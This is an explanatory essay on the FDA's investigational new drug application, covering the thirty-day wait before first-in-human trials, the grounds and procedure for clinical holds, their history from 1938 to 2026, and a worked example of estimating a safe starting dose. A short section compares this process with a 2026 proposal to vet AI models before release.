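# The FDA's thirty-day wait and clinical hold as a model for holding back AI releases

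## How an unapproved drug reaches its first human trial in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and it also oversees the human trials that come before any sale. Anyone who wants to run such a trial with an unapproved drug must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the IND goes into effect thirty days after the agency receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, or sooner if the agency tells the applicant to go ahead. A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. No doctor may give the drug to a human subject until the IND is in effect.

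A trial can therefore begin without anyone at FDA approving it. This seemingly loose safety check makes more sense in the context of the rest of drug law, which treats testing a drug very differently from selling it.

### The shipping ban and the exemption from it

Section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as printed in govinfo's *New drugs*, forbids anyone to send a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. On its own, this ban would make approval nearly impossible, because the FDA approves drugs on evidence from human trials, and the doctors who run those trials cannot get the drug until someone ships it to them.

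Part 312 of the federal drug regulations, published in the government's online eCFR as *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), opens by exempting a drug from premarket approval while an investigational new drug application (IND) for it is in effect. The applicant may then lawfully ship the drug for clinical investigations. The exemption covers only research, so the applicant may not promote the drug as safe or effective or distribute it commercially, and needs written authorization from FDA before charging trial subjects for it.

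Under the statutory definition given in GAO (1976), a General Accounting Office audit, a "new drug" is one that qualified experts do not generally recognize as safe and effective for the use on its label. A medicine already in pharmacies can therefore need an IND when somebody wants to test it for another disease, although the current rules exempt many such studies if they do not significantly raise the risk and the results will not support a change to the label. The thirty-day wait matters most for a first-in-human trial, because all the evidence about the drug's dangers before then comes from animals and laboratory dishes.

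Gathering that evidence is the main work before filing. FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), a draft rule, put the usual length of animal toxicity testing at one week to three months, depending on the length of the planned human trial. The applicant then assembles the IND, which contains the animal results, the drug's composition and method of manufacture, any earlier experience in humans, a general plan for the coming year, and a protocol for each study. The protocol sets who may take part, at what doses, and how the doctors will watch for harm. In the 1970s, according to GAO, a physician, a chemist, and a pharmacologist at FDA reviewed the file together to judge whether the drug was reasonably safe to study in humans.

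### Sponsors, investigators, boards and phases

The sponsor files the IND and takes responsibility for the trial. The definition in the eCFR covers government agencies, universities and individual doctors as well as drug companies. The investigator conducts the trial, and subjects receive the drug under the investigator's direction. A doctor who does both jobs is a sponsor-investigator.

Sponsor-investigators file enough INDs to distort the statistics. In 1983 FDA estimated that it received about 1,100 INDs a year. Sponsor-investigators filed 45 percent of them, 30 percent were requests from physicians to treat patients with an unapproved drug, and only 25 percent were commercial. The mix has surely changed since, but a raw count of INDs still gives a professor's small exploratory study the same weight as a company's first step toward a billion-dollar product.

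Every trial under an IND also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of scientific, medical and lay members that usually belongs to the hospital or university where the trial will run. Separately from FDA, the IRB judges whether the study is ethically acceptable and whether subjects will be told enough to give informed consent. On the IND's cover sheet, the sponsor promises that an IRB will review each study at the start and keep reviewing it, and that promise still applies after the thirty days end.

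Two FDA centres review INDs. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles vaccines, cell and gene therapies and other biological products. The split and the uneven workload both go back decades. GAO found that in June 1974 CDER's forerunner had about 4,200 active INDs and CBER's had 415. GAO also thought the two bureaus should treat sponsors and investigators more uniformly.

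Trials of a new drug normally run in three phases, and the regulations attach rough numbers to each.

- Phase 1 includes the first use in humans, generally in 20 to 80 people, who may be patients or healthy volunteers. Investigators raise the dose, record side effects and learn how the body processes the drug.
- Phase 2 asks whether the drug works in patients with the disease, usually in no more than several hundred of them.
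- Phase 3 takes in several hundred to several thousand people and supplies the fuller record of benefits and risks on which FDA bases approval and doctors' labelling.

The phases can overlap, and animal work continues alongside them. FDA's 1983 account mentions animal studies of one to two years that look for cancers and other slow harms. Sponsors usually start these studies only once a drug appears to have a market, so a first-in-human trial begins before the long-term animal results are available. This is tolerable because the trial is small and short.

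FDA wrote in 1983 that only 20 percent of new chemical compounds studied under an IND reached a marketing application. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* (Nightingale, 1981), a survey by an FDA official, estimated that about 90 percent of investigational drugs went no further than the first two phases. The two estimates differ somewhat and both are more than forty years old, but on either one, a rule about starting trials covers far more drugs than a rule about selling them.

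### Testing by default, selling by permission

To sell a drug, the sponsor has to file a second and far larger application, either a new drug application (NDA) or, for a biological product, a biologics license application. For a Phase 1 trial, FDA asks whether a small experiment would expose its subjects to unreasonable risk, but for marketing it asks whether the drug is safe and effective for the use on the label. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. Randall (2001) reports in *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*, a primer for Congress, that many people consider these standards the most demanding in the world.

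The two procedures also differ in what happens when the FDA misses its deadline. The IND is a default-proceed rule, under which the trial may begin if the agency has not responded by the deadline. Marketing is under a default-block rule, because section 505(a) bans it until an approval takes effect, even if the deadline has passed. In a separate report on slow drug approvals, GAO explained that the FDA must approve a marketing application within 180 days or offer the applicant a hearing on its deficiencies, though the two sides can agree to extend the time.

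If an FDA reviewer falls behind on an IND, the trial starts anyway and the subjects bear the risk, whereas a delay on an NDA keeps the drug off the market, which hurts the company and patients who might have benefited. I think this difference is defensible mainly because a first trial exposes a few dozen people who have consented and whom doctors watch closely, while a marketed drug can reach millions who have never heard of the trial.

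### How the thirty days arrived

American law once applied a default-proceed rule to drug sales as well. In 1937 a company marketed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing it in animals or people. The solvent was a poison chemically related to antifreeze, and the product killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which for the first time required companies to submit safety data before marketing a drug. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the government had sixty days to evaluate the data, extendable to 180, and a company that had heard nothing after sixty days could start selling.

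The 1938 act required much less for testing. According to GAO, before 1962 nobody had to notify FDA that a drug was being tested in humans. Junod, a historian, writes that the act gave FDA authority to write rules for investigational drugs, but that the agency did not use it to regulate trials until 1961.

Thalidomide showed that patients could be given a drug FDA had not approved for sale. It was a sedative sold in Europe, where it caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. FDA never approved it because its reviewer Frances Kelsey had concerns. Meanwhile, the company had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. Junod reports that more than a dozen affected babies are believed to have been born in the United States as a result.

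In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which abolished the sixty-day default, so a company now needed FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug. The amendments also required companies to prove effectiveness and required informed consent in drug trials. FDA's investigational drug rules followed in 1963, and from June of that year sponsors had to file an IND. This was originally called a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug", and in it the sponsor notified FDA that it was claiming an exemption from the shipping ban.

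The thirty-day wait began later than many accounts suggest. Nightingale lists it among the requirements "under the 1962 amendments", and Junod describes the 1963 system as one of notification and approval before human trials. GAO dates the wait to procedures that FDA issued on 14 August 1970, and states that sponsors could previously begin testing immediately after submitting the IND. GAO's date deserves the most trust because GAO was auditing this process only six years after the change. By its account, sponsors had to file an IND for seven years before FDA also required them to wait. GAO states that the wait was meant to let FDA check that the application was complete and that patients would not face unwarranted risks.

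The same audit suggests that a trial could be badly run even if the file reviewed before it started was acceptable, and that FDA was doing little to find out. By mid-1974 about 250,000 people were taking part in trials under some 4,600 active INDs. FDA inspections since 1972 had yielded information on consent for 172 investigators, and 67 of them, or 39 percent, had not complied with the consent rules. Among sponsor-investigators, 26 out of 52 had not complied. These numbers do not measure whether the thirty-day review caught dangerous proposals.

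By the early 1980s, industry was complaining that FDA examined early trials too closely. In 1981 the agency asked whether local IRBs could review certain INDs in its place, and it received more than 200 comments. No category of commenter wanted IRBs to have sole responsibility, and most pointed to the boards' lack of expertise in toxicology, chemistry and pharmacology. The 1983 proposal raised the possibility of private "outside review boards" that a sponsor could choose instead of FDA to review its first trials. Opponents worried that sponsors would shop around for a permissive board, especially where a sponsor also funded the board's institution. They also argued that there was little delay to remove, because research could already proceed within thirty days of filing in 90 percent of cases. FDA leaned against the idea, and the current regulations contain no such option.

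FDA's final rule of March 1987, known in the field as the IND Rewrite, is the basis of today's part 312. It wrote the clinical hold into the regulations, though the agency was already imposing holds in practice. It also narrowed FDA's review of Phase 1 trials to the safety of subjects and left the scientific design largely to sponsors. One commenter objected that nobody can judge a study's safety without judging its science. In the preamble, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency conceded that some poorly designed studies might now go ahead, but it thought this unlikely to happen often and accepted the risk to remove obstacles to innovation at an early stage. I find the objection stronger than the reply, at least for trials where the dosing schedule is the main hazard, but FDA did keep the power to stop a study whose design endangers its subjects.

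Until November 1997, the thirty-day wait rested on FDA's own rules, which the agency could have rewritten. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act then added both the wait and the clinical hold to section 505(i) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so removing either one now takes an act of Congress. FDA soon changed its regulations on holds as well. Under *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999), the agency committed, from 28 April 1999, to answer in writing when a sponsor asks it to lift a hold.

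### Why AI policy looks at this rule

In 2026 the rule drew attention outside medicine. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said on 6 May that the administration was studying a process to release AI models once they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that, Fortune (2026) reported, lets the government vet frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for up to a month before their public release. The review is voluntary, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted that an earlier version had allowed ninety days. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the FDA analogy collapsed when Trump cancelled the signing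 of a draft for fear of slowing innovation. One problem with the analogy is that it mixes two procedures. Release only after proof of safety describes marketing approval, which FDA must grant, while a review that ends after thirty days is much closer to the IND.

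## The rules for the thirty-day wait and the clinical hold

The thirty days run from the date FDA receives the application, and the agency must tell the sponsor that date in writing. Under section 312.40 of the eCFR, once the thirty days end, the sponsor may ship the drug to the investigators named in the IND, and the investigators may start giving it to subjects. FDA can also notify the sponsor that the trial may begin sooner.

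The regulation doesn't specify what FDA's staff do in the meantime. CDER and CBER each have a manual for that, and the manuals differ in some details that matter to sponsors.

### From receipt to day 30

FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026) sets out CBER's current procedure. Each member of the review team reads the part of the file for their discipline. A reviewer who finds a possible reason for a hold alerts the project manager, who calls an internal meeting with the relevant branch chief. CBER aims, "as resources allow", to send the sponsor any request for more information by day 21, which leaves nine days for the sponsor to reply and the reviewers to read the reply. At least two business days before the day-30 deadline, the project manager passes the team's recommendation to the director of the clinical division, who decides.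 If day 30 falls on a weekend or a holiday, staff must contact the sponsor on the last working day before it.

CDER's manual *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) sets review deadlines that depend on whether the reviewer recommends a hold. A reviewer who does must file the review by day 30, or file a memo describing the deficiencies by then and the full review by day 60. A reviewer who sees no reason for a hold has until day 60. The written assessment of a drug that was allowed to proceed may therefore reach FDA's archive a month after the first subject received it. Under the manual, reviewers should generally not raise deficiencies that would matter only in a marketing application.

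If FDA has no objection, it typically does not send a letter of approval when the thirty days end, according to UNC's university guide, *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process*. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a full team studied the file and found it acceptable or nobody finished reading it. Both centres have a policy of reviewing every new IND within the month, but the trial may lawfully start even if they haven't done so. The legal texts don't show how often that happens.

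The FDA can also write to a sponsor about its concerns without ordering a hold. Under section 312.41, these comments are advisory unless a hold order comes with them, so the sponsor does not have to change the trial or even reply. A sensible sponsor will usually listen, because the FDA will later decide whether it can sell the drug, but a reviewer who wants to be certain that a trial does not start on day 30 needs a hold.

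### What FDA must find

FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial, whether proposed or under way, if it finds any of five things:

- The trial exposes subjects, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators named in the IND lack the scientific training and experience to conduct the trial.
- The investigator brochure, in which the sponsor tells the trial's doctors what it knows about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
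- The IND does not contain enough of the required information to assess the risks to subjects.
- The drug is meant for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their future offspring.

The last ground protects access to trials. FDA cannot use it if the trial concerns only one sex, if the subjects do not have the disease, or if another trial has enrolled the excluded group, is enrolling it, or will enroll it within a reasonable time. FDA can stop a trial for missing information without showing that the drug is dangerous, so that ground deserves more attention than its place in the list suggests.

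FDA's public explanation of holds gives examples of problems that can justify one. A batch may contain impurities that could harm people, or that the sponsor has not characterised well enough to show whether they could. The drug may break down chemically before the trial ends. The animal studies may not support the planned dose or length of treatment. In another example, the drug has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction, and the sponsor plans to dose all the subjects at the same time instead of staggering them. FDA has left most questions of Phase 1 design to sponsors since 1987, but it evidently treats a dangerous dosing schedule as a safety problem. This answers much of the objection that nobody can judge a trial's safety without judging its science.

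Poor manufacturing is a ground for terminating an IND, but it is not on the list of grounds for a clinical hold. FDA explained in the 1987 preamble that the omission has no practical effect, because FDA can hold a trial on the risk ground if poor manufacturing creates an unreasonable and significant risk.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk. Under CBER's manual, staff considering a hold on an active IND weigh what they know about the drug and similar products, along with the status and phase of the trial. This flexibility is hard to avoid, because a risk that would be unacceptable for a healthy volunteer may be acceptable for a dying patient. But it also means that nobody can tell from the regulation alone which trials FDA will stop, or whether two divisions would treat the same file alike.

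FDA can hold a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial on any of these grounds, and also if the trial's plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Several commenters in the 1987 rulemaking wanted FDA to drop this additional ground. Some argued that the agency had no mandate to stop a trial over scientific weaknesses alone, and one thought it wrong to interrupt an expensive programme without a well-founded concern for subjects' safety. FDA answered that a trial with no scientific or regulatory value should not expose anyone to risk, and that it had chosen the word "clearly" to put a substantial burden on itself. The answer is persuasive on ethics, since people accept the risks of a late-stage trial partly because the results are supposed to help somebody.

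A longer set of grounds applies to any study that is not "adequate and well-controlled", the standard of rigour that FDA expects of the evidence for an approval. FDA may hold such a study in these cases:

- it is drawing patients away from a rigorous trial or otherwise interfering with one;
- there is not enough of the drug for both;
- rigorous trials have already strongly suggested that the drug does not work;
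- another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk;
- FDA has already approved the drug for the same use in the same patients;
- the sponsor of the rigorous trial is not pursuing marketing approval diligently;
- the Commissioner, who heads FDA, determines that the study would not be in the public interest.

Most of these conditions fit a drug that is well into development. But the wording does not limit them to later phases, so FDA could also hold a Phase 1 study on grounds beyond the five listed for that phase. The public-interest ground is very broad. Expanded access, in which patients receive an unapproved drug as treatment, has its own criteria, and FDA may hold a programme that does not meet them.

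### How FDA imposes a hold

Before ordering a hold, FDA must try to discuss the problem with the sponsor and resolve it, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. CDER requires a manager who is a team leader or above to take part in the discussion. At CBER, the branch chief must agree that the concern is real before anyone raises it with the sponsor.

FDA has added two exceptions for CBER's staff. They may impose a hold without discussion if they have tried and failed to reach the sponsor, or if the sponsor reports that it has stopped its own trial for safety reasons and is investigating. In the second case, a hold prevents the sponsor from restarting the trial without FDA's permission.

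In its October 2000 guidance on replies to holds, FDA said that discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients, but it gave no figures. If a sponsor adds blood tests to its protocol on day 25 and the reviewers are satisfied, FDA issues no order, and the change does not appear in a count of holds. Anyone who looks only at the regulations and the orders will therefore underestimate how much the thirty-day review changes trials.

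The director of the division that reviews the IND decides on clinical holds. The regulation allows someone else to issue the order on the director's behalf, but at CDER only division directors and acting directors have the authority, and they may not delegate it further. They consult the head of their office if they need to. At CBER, the clinical division director also makes the final decision, and a January 2026 revision of the center's procedure removed a step in which staff notified senior leadership of holds. In the FDA's hierarchy, these directors are therefore close to the people who read the file and several levels below the politically appointed commissioner.

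FDA can order a hold by telephone, fax or email. If CDER first gives the order by telephone, the division director joins the call for a commercial IND, while a project manager may call a sponsor-investigator on the director's behalf. The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain why. FDA must then send a letter with the full reasons as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after imposing the hold. Under both manuals, the letter must also set out the steps the sponsor should take to fix the problems. FDA had proposed a 15-day limit for this letter but doubled it in the final rule, saying that 15 days might not be enough for a complete explanation. A sponsor that learns of a hold on day 30 may therefore wait until day 60 for the detailed reasons, and it can hardly write a full reply without them.

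Under a clinical hold, no subject may receive the drug if the trial has not started. If the trial is under way, the sponsor may not give the drug to new subjects, and patients already in the trial should stop taking it unless FDA specifically permits them to continue for their safety. A partial hold applies these restrictions to only part of the work, such as one protocol or one site.

### After a hold, silence keeps the trial stopped

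FDA has to order a hold to prevent a trial, but once it has done so, the trial may start or resume only after FDA notifies the sponsor that it may proceed. A held trial is therefore blocked by default, like a drug awaiting marketing approval.

The change of default makes sense. If FDA is silent through day 30 of an ordinary review, it may have found nothing wrong. But once a division director has named a specific defect, a month of silence is no evidence that the defect has been fixed.

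To get the hold lifted, the sponsor sends FDA a written request to remove it, along with a complete response. CDER's manual defines a complete response as one that addresses all the deficiencies in the hold letter, and it distinguishes addressing a deficiency from resolving it. For example, if FDA has asked for a longer animal study, a sponsor can address the issue by arguing, with data, that its existing study is long enough. The sponsor is then entitled to a decision, even if the argument doesn't convince the reviewers.

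The FDA must answer a complete response in writing within 30 days and give its reasons. It may lift the hold, replace a full hold with a partial one, or keep the hold in place, and it may rely on new deficiencies that it finds in the response. According to the October 2000 guidance, sending extra material during the 30 days does not automatically lengthen the wait. The FDA's review division may read the material in the time remaining or restart the 30-day period from the date the material arrived.

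The agency also decides whether a response is complete, which gives it considerable control over its own deadline. CDER tells the sponsor within 14 days if something is missing. CBER can take up to 30 days, so a company with a gene therapy can wait a month before learning that its response was incomplete and the review period never started.

The statute is worded more favorably to sponsors than FDA's regulation. Section 505(i)(3)(C), as FDA quoted it in the 2000 guidance, requires a written decision with reasons within 30 days of "any written request" to remove a hold. The regulation adds the condition that the sponsor's response be complete. FDA could argue that a letter rejecting an incomplete response is itself a written decision, and CBER's practice of sending such a letter within 30 days fits that reading, though Congress may have intended a different kind of answer.

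FDA also sometimes misses its deadline for answering complete responses. The regulation explicitly bars the sponsor from proceeding in that case. FDA staff telephone the sponsor to discuss the review's progress and what they are doing to finish it. CDER's manual describes such delays as rare, and FDA's early targets allowed for some. In an agreement tied to the fees that drug companies pay for reviews, the agency committed to answering at least 75 percent of complete responses on time in fiscal year 1998, and 90 percent from 1999 to 2002. The targets covered only commercial INDs, so they did not apply to a professor's own trial, for example.

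### Appeal, inactive status and termination

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask FDA to reconsider. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as trouble scheduling a meeting or getting a reply to an inquiry. For scientific and medical disputes, the sponsor talks to the reviewing officials and may then ask for a meeting with them and their managers. The sponsor may bring its own consultants and suggest that FDA invite outside experts, but FDA decides whether to invite them. The regulation sets no deadline for resolving such a dispute, and the trial remains on hold while it continues.

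FDA had earlier tried a formal appeals process and abandoned it. FDA said in 1987 that sponsors had rarely used the process successfully in the more than a year it was in effect. Commenters found it too complicated for small disputes and too rigid for major ones. They wanted the right to take a major scientific dispute to one of FDA's standing advisory committees of outside experts. Under the current rule, FDA may refer a dispute to such a committee but does not have to.

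If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year or more, FDA may move the IND to inactive status. It must first notify the sponsor, who has 30 days to explain why the IND should stay active. Commenters in 1987 wanted FDA to do this only when the sponsor had stopped contesting the hold. FDA refused because it wanted to be able to "clear the books", but accepted that a continuing dispute could be a legitimate reason to leave an IND active. Once the IND is inactive, the sponsor must have the remaining stocks of the drug returned or otherwise disposed of.

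A sponsor that wants to revive an inactive IND files a protocol amendment and waits another thirty days, after which it may resume unless FDA imposes a hold. The rules appear to conflict when a hold caused the inactivity. Read alone, the section on inactive status would let the sponsor resume if FDA did not respond within thirty days, but the section on holds forbids resumption until FDA gives notice. The cautious reading is that the old hold remains in force, and a sponsor would be unwise to rely on the other reading because doing so could endanger patients.

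FDA may terminate the IND after five years of inactivity. It can also terminate an IND for many other reasons, including false statements in the file, failure to report serious side effects, and commercial promotion of the drug. Termination ends every trial under the IND, and the sponsor gets much more procedural protection than it does under a hold. FDA must first propose the termination in writing and allow 30 days for a correction or explanation. If it rejects the sponsor's explanation, it must offer a hearing. FDA may terminate first and offer the hearing afterwards only if there is an immediate and substantial danger to health, and the director of CDER or CBER must issue that order.

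### Emergency research and protocol changes

The default does not apply to emergency research in which investigators cannot obtain consent, for example because the patients arrive unconscious. The sponsor must file a separate IND for such a study. FDA must give its written determination within 30 days, but the study may not begin without FDA's written authorization, even if the agency misses that deadline.

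FDA's reviewers have the same thirty days here as for any other IND, so a shortage of time cannot explain the stricter rule. The relevant difference is that an unconscious patient cannot read about the risks and decline, as an ordinary subject can. Being able to decline offers some protection if FDA's review was hurried or never finished. Because unconscious patients lack that protection, the rule requires somebody at FDA to take responsibility for allowing the study.

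The rules for changing a trial are much lighter. Once an IND is in effect, a sponsor can add a new study without another thirty-day wait by sending FDA the protocol and obtaining the IRB's approval, in either order. The same two steps are enough for a higher dose, longer treatment or a significant increase in the number of subjects. If a change removes an apparent immediate hazard to subjects, the sponsor may make it at once and notify FDA afterwards. Changes to a Phase 1 design that do not affect critical safety assessments need only appear in the annual report.

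A sponsor could therefore wait thirty days for a cautious first study, then submit a protocol with a much higher dose on day 31 and begin as soon as the IRB agreed. FDA can stop such a study with a hold, or prevent it in advance with a partial hold that lets the current trial run but blocks further ones. If it does neither, the IRB may be the only body that has examined the new dose before subjects receive it. Commenters in the early 1980s had warned FDA that these boards lacked expertise in toxicology. The thirty-day wait is mainly a check on a drug's first entry into human testing and a much weaker check on what follows.

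Sponsors often cannot tell whether FDA has looked at an amendment. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes a planned tracker that would show them in real time when the agency has reviewed an amendment and sees no need for further action.

### The dispute over notice and hearings in 1987

A hold can stop a programme that a company's future depends on, and FDA can impose one by telephone if a single division director decides to. When the agency proposed to write this practice into its regulations, several commenters asked for more protection. One wanted 48 hours' notice of a hold imposed for safety reasons and longer notice of any other, with a right to meet or telephone the responsible official before the hold took effect. The same commenter complained that FDA's promise to "attempt to discuss" a problem could mean anything from a casual phone call to a formal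 meeting. Another accepted immediate holds where the safety and rights of subjects were at risk, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had used up all its appeals, including a hearing.

FDA refused to commit to a fixed period of notice before a hold, because its contact with a sponsor would depend on how imminent the danger was and whether the right people were available on both sides. It argued that its reviewers had little time, since a trial could begin thirty days after filing and could then change significantly in direction or scope without advance notice. The hold procedure was informal for that reason. FDA did make smaller concessions in the final rule, which required a brief explanation at the time of the hold and a precise statement of which studies it covered, and let FDA lift a hold by telephone.

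The refusal was right for new INDs. A reviewer who found a serious problem on day 29 could not give 48 hours' notice before the trial became lawful. Under a default-proceed rule, a hold that had to wait for a hearing would be useless because the trial would begin first.

FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) explains that proceedings to disqualify an investigator, which include the chance of a hearing, generally take many months or years. The investigator may keep treating subjects until the proceedings end. A clinical hold can protect those subjects immediately, and FDA may impose one on preliminary but credible evidence, such as a report from an institutional review board or a sponsor received before any inspection. FDA expected to use holds this way infrequently.

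The argument from urgency is much weaker when FDA wants to stop a Phase 3 trial that is already running only because of its design. No thirty-day deadline is about to expire, and nobody is assumed to be in unusual danger. A few days' notice would have done little harm in this case, which FDA's reply did not treat separately. It is also troubling that a sponsor facing termination can demand a hearing, while a sponsor whose trials have been on hold for a year has only the informal appeal, even though such a hold may be just as likely to put a small company out of business.

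The time reviewers have may now change. On 24 June 2026 FDA published a proposal for an Expedited IND pilot, in which approved research institutions such as academic medical centres would help sponsors develop and review the protocols for first-in-human trials. Sponsors would submit the IND in pieces, and FDA would comment on each as it arrived. Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials*, a legal commentary, notes that the pilot does not alter FDA's authority over INDs, so the private institutions would not replace its review, as the outside boards suggested in 1983 might have done. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reported the formal launch on 15 September. If reviewers know most of a file before the thirty days begin, FDA will find it harder to argue that it has no time to warn a sponsor of a hold. The administration's budget submission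 for fiscal year 2027 goes further and proposes a faster, risk-based alternative to the IND for certain Phase 1 trials.

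## Insufficient information as a ground for a hold

Under the eCFR text, FDA may hold a study in any phase if the IND does not contain enough of the information listed in section 312.23 to assess the risks to subjects. FDA can use this ground without finding anything wrong with the trial itself, which most other grounds require.

FDA's summary in the preamble to the 1987 rule obscured this by describing Phase 1 holds as limited to situations with an unreasonable and significant risk to human subjects, which is only one of the grounds in the rule. The summary is defensible if giving people a drug whose risks nobody can assess is itself an unreasonable risk. But a sponsor who read only the summary would have expected FDA to have to prove more than the rule requires.

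### What the file must contain

The manufacturing part of an IND has to let reviewers check the drug's identity, quality, purity and strength. The sponsor names the manufacturer, describes how it makes the active ingredient and the finished product, and lists the components, including any used in the process that may not remain in the product. The sponsor also supplies evidence that the drug will remain stable through the animal studies and the trial.

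The sponsor must explain which animal results led it to conclude that the trial is reasonably safe, name the people who reached that conclusion, and give their qualifications. It must provide a full table of data for each toxicity study that mainly supports the trial's safety. Depending on the drug, the file may also need studies of effects on reproduction and the developing fetus, or on the skin, eyes or lungs if the drug enters the body through them.

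If people have already taken the drug, the sponsor must report what it knows about their experience, including any published work relevant to safety. It must also list any countries that withdrew the drug from sale for reasons that might relate to safety or effectiveness. The protocol must state how doses will be chosen, the highest planned dose and how long each subject will take the drug. Some drugs require additional data, such as enough information about a radioactive drug to calculate how much radiation a subject's organs will absorb.

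FDA expects more information as a drug moves through the phases:

| Part of the file | Phase 1 | Phases 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Mainly the raw materials and active ingredient, with limited stability data for a short trial | Information on larger-scale production, with final specifications by the end of the investigations |
| Animal studies | Enough to support the planned doses and length of treatment | Further studies as more people take the drug or take it for longer |
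| Earlier human use | Whatever exists, which may be nothing | Relevant results from the earlier trials |
| Protocol | An outline, with detail only where safety depends on it | A detailed plan, with alternatives for foreseeable changes |

The amount of information required also depends on how novel the drug is, how thoroughly it has been studied, and what risks are known or suspected. The regulation sets no minimum number of studies or animals, and sponsors are expected to use "considerable discretion" over what they submit.

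FDA's *Content and Format of Investigational New Drug Applications* (1995) was meant to show sponsors how little information a Phase 1 file needed. A file that followed the guidance should usually fit into two or three ring binders. Most sponsors had concluded that FDA wanted final, quality-audited reports of every animal study, and they often delayed filing for several months to get them. FDA agreed to accept a summary based on unaudited drafts if the studies were complete and the final reports were available within 120 days of the start of the human trial.

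A subject may therefore take a drug before anyone has finished auditing the animal evidence. FDA accepted this because, as far as it knew, audits rarely changed findings in ways that mattered to human safety. It promised to compare early and late reports after two or three years and required sponsors to report any new finding that could affect subjects. FDA still lists the guidance as final.

### A starting dose worked through

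In particular, the information in the file has to support the choice of dose for the first subject. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) recommends a method for healthy adult volunteers, but a sponsor may use another method if it can justify the result.

Suppose a company has tested a drug in rats and monkeys. The following calculation uses animal doses and conversion factors from FDA's examples.

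1. **Find the highest dose that did no significant harm.** Toxicologists call this the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL. It is the highest dose that does not significantly increase adverse effects compared with a control group. Suppose that it is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) in both species.
2. **Convert each animal dose to a human equivalent dose.** FDA does this by body surface area. A rat has about 6 kg of weight per square metre of surface, a monkey 12 and an adult human 37. The rat dose is therefore 50 × 6 = 300 mg per square metre, and dividing by 37 gives about 8 mg/kg in a human. The same calculation for the monkey gives about 16 mg/kg.
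3. **Choose the species.** Without evidence that one animal predicts human reactions better, FDA uses the one with the lowest human equivalent dose. Here that is the rat, at 8 mg/kg.
4. **Divide by a safety factor, normally 10.** This gives 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 mg for a person weighing 60 kg.
5. **Compare the result with the dose at which the drug starts to work.** If animal studies suggest that the drug would already be active below 48 mg, the sponsor may need to start lower.

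The result is the maximum recommended starting dose, and the sponsor may choose a lower dose. The maximum doesn't determine how quickly investigators may raise the dose afterwards.

The safety factor allows for several unknowns. People may be more sensitive than animals or absorb the drug differently, and animals can't report symptoms such as headaches. FDA recommends a larger factor if the animals suffered irreversible damage or died without explanation, if a small increase in dose made the harm much worse, or if the drug acts on a target that no earlier drug has been tested against in humans. A factor of 20 would cut the starting dose to 24 mg. A smaller factor may be enough for a drug from a familiar class with predictable, reversible effects. FDA acknowledges that the size of the adjustment is largely a matter of judgment.

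Even the conversion in step 2 is partly a convention. In general form, it is:

human equivalent dose = animal dose × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^0.33

In later analyses of the cancer-drug data behind this method, an exponent of 0.25 fitted better. For a 250-gram rat, that exponent would give a human equivalent dose of about 12.7 mg/kg and a starting dose of 76 mg instead of 48 mg. FDA kept 0.33 because it produces lower doses, and conceded that no data show the best way to convert a NOAEL. The sponsor and the reviewer can still do the same calculation before the sponsor submits the file, and they know which assumptions are in dispute.

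### How a gap in the file breaks the calculation

Some gaps stop the calculation at step 1. If even the lowest dose in the rat study damaged the animals' livers, the company has no NOAEL for rats. It knows only a dose that causes harm, and FDA does not generally accept such a dose as a basis for a safe starting dose in healthy volunteers. The company would have to repeat the study at lower doses.

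A gap is more dangerous when the dose can still be calculated without the missing data. Suppose the company never did the rat study. The monkey data alone would give 16 mg/kg, and dividing by 10 would give a starting dose of 96 mg, twice what the full evidence supports. Nothing in that calculation would look wrong, so a reviewer has to look for missing studies as well as check the numbers.

The same problem arises if the animals received a single dose and the trial will give people the drug every day for two weeks, because the NOAEL describes a different exposure from the trial's. A study of the right exposure can also be too poor to use. FDA's examples of reasons for a hold include a sponsor relying on poor-quality toxicity studies that were done outside the federal laboratory standards, are hard to interpret, and contain a safety signal that nobody has properly followed up.

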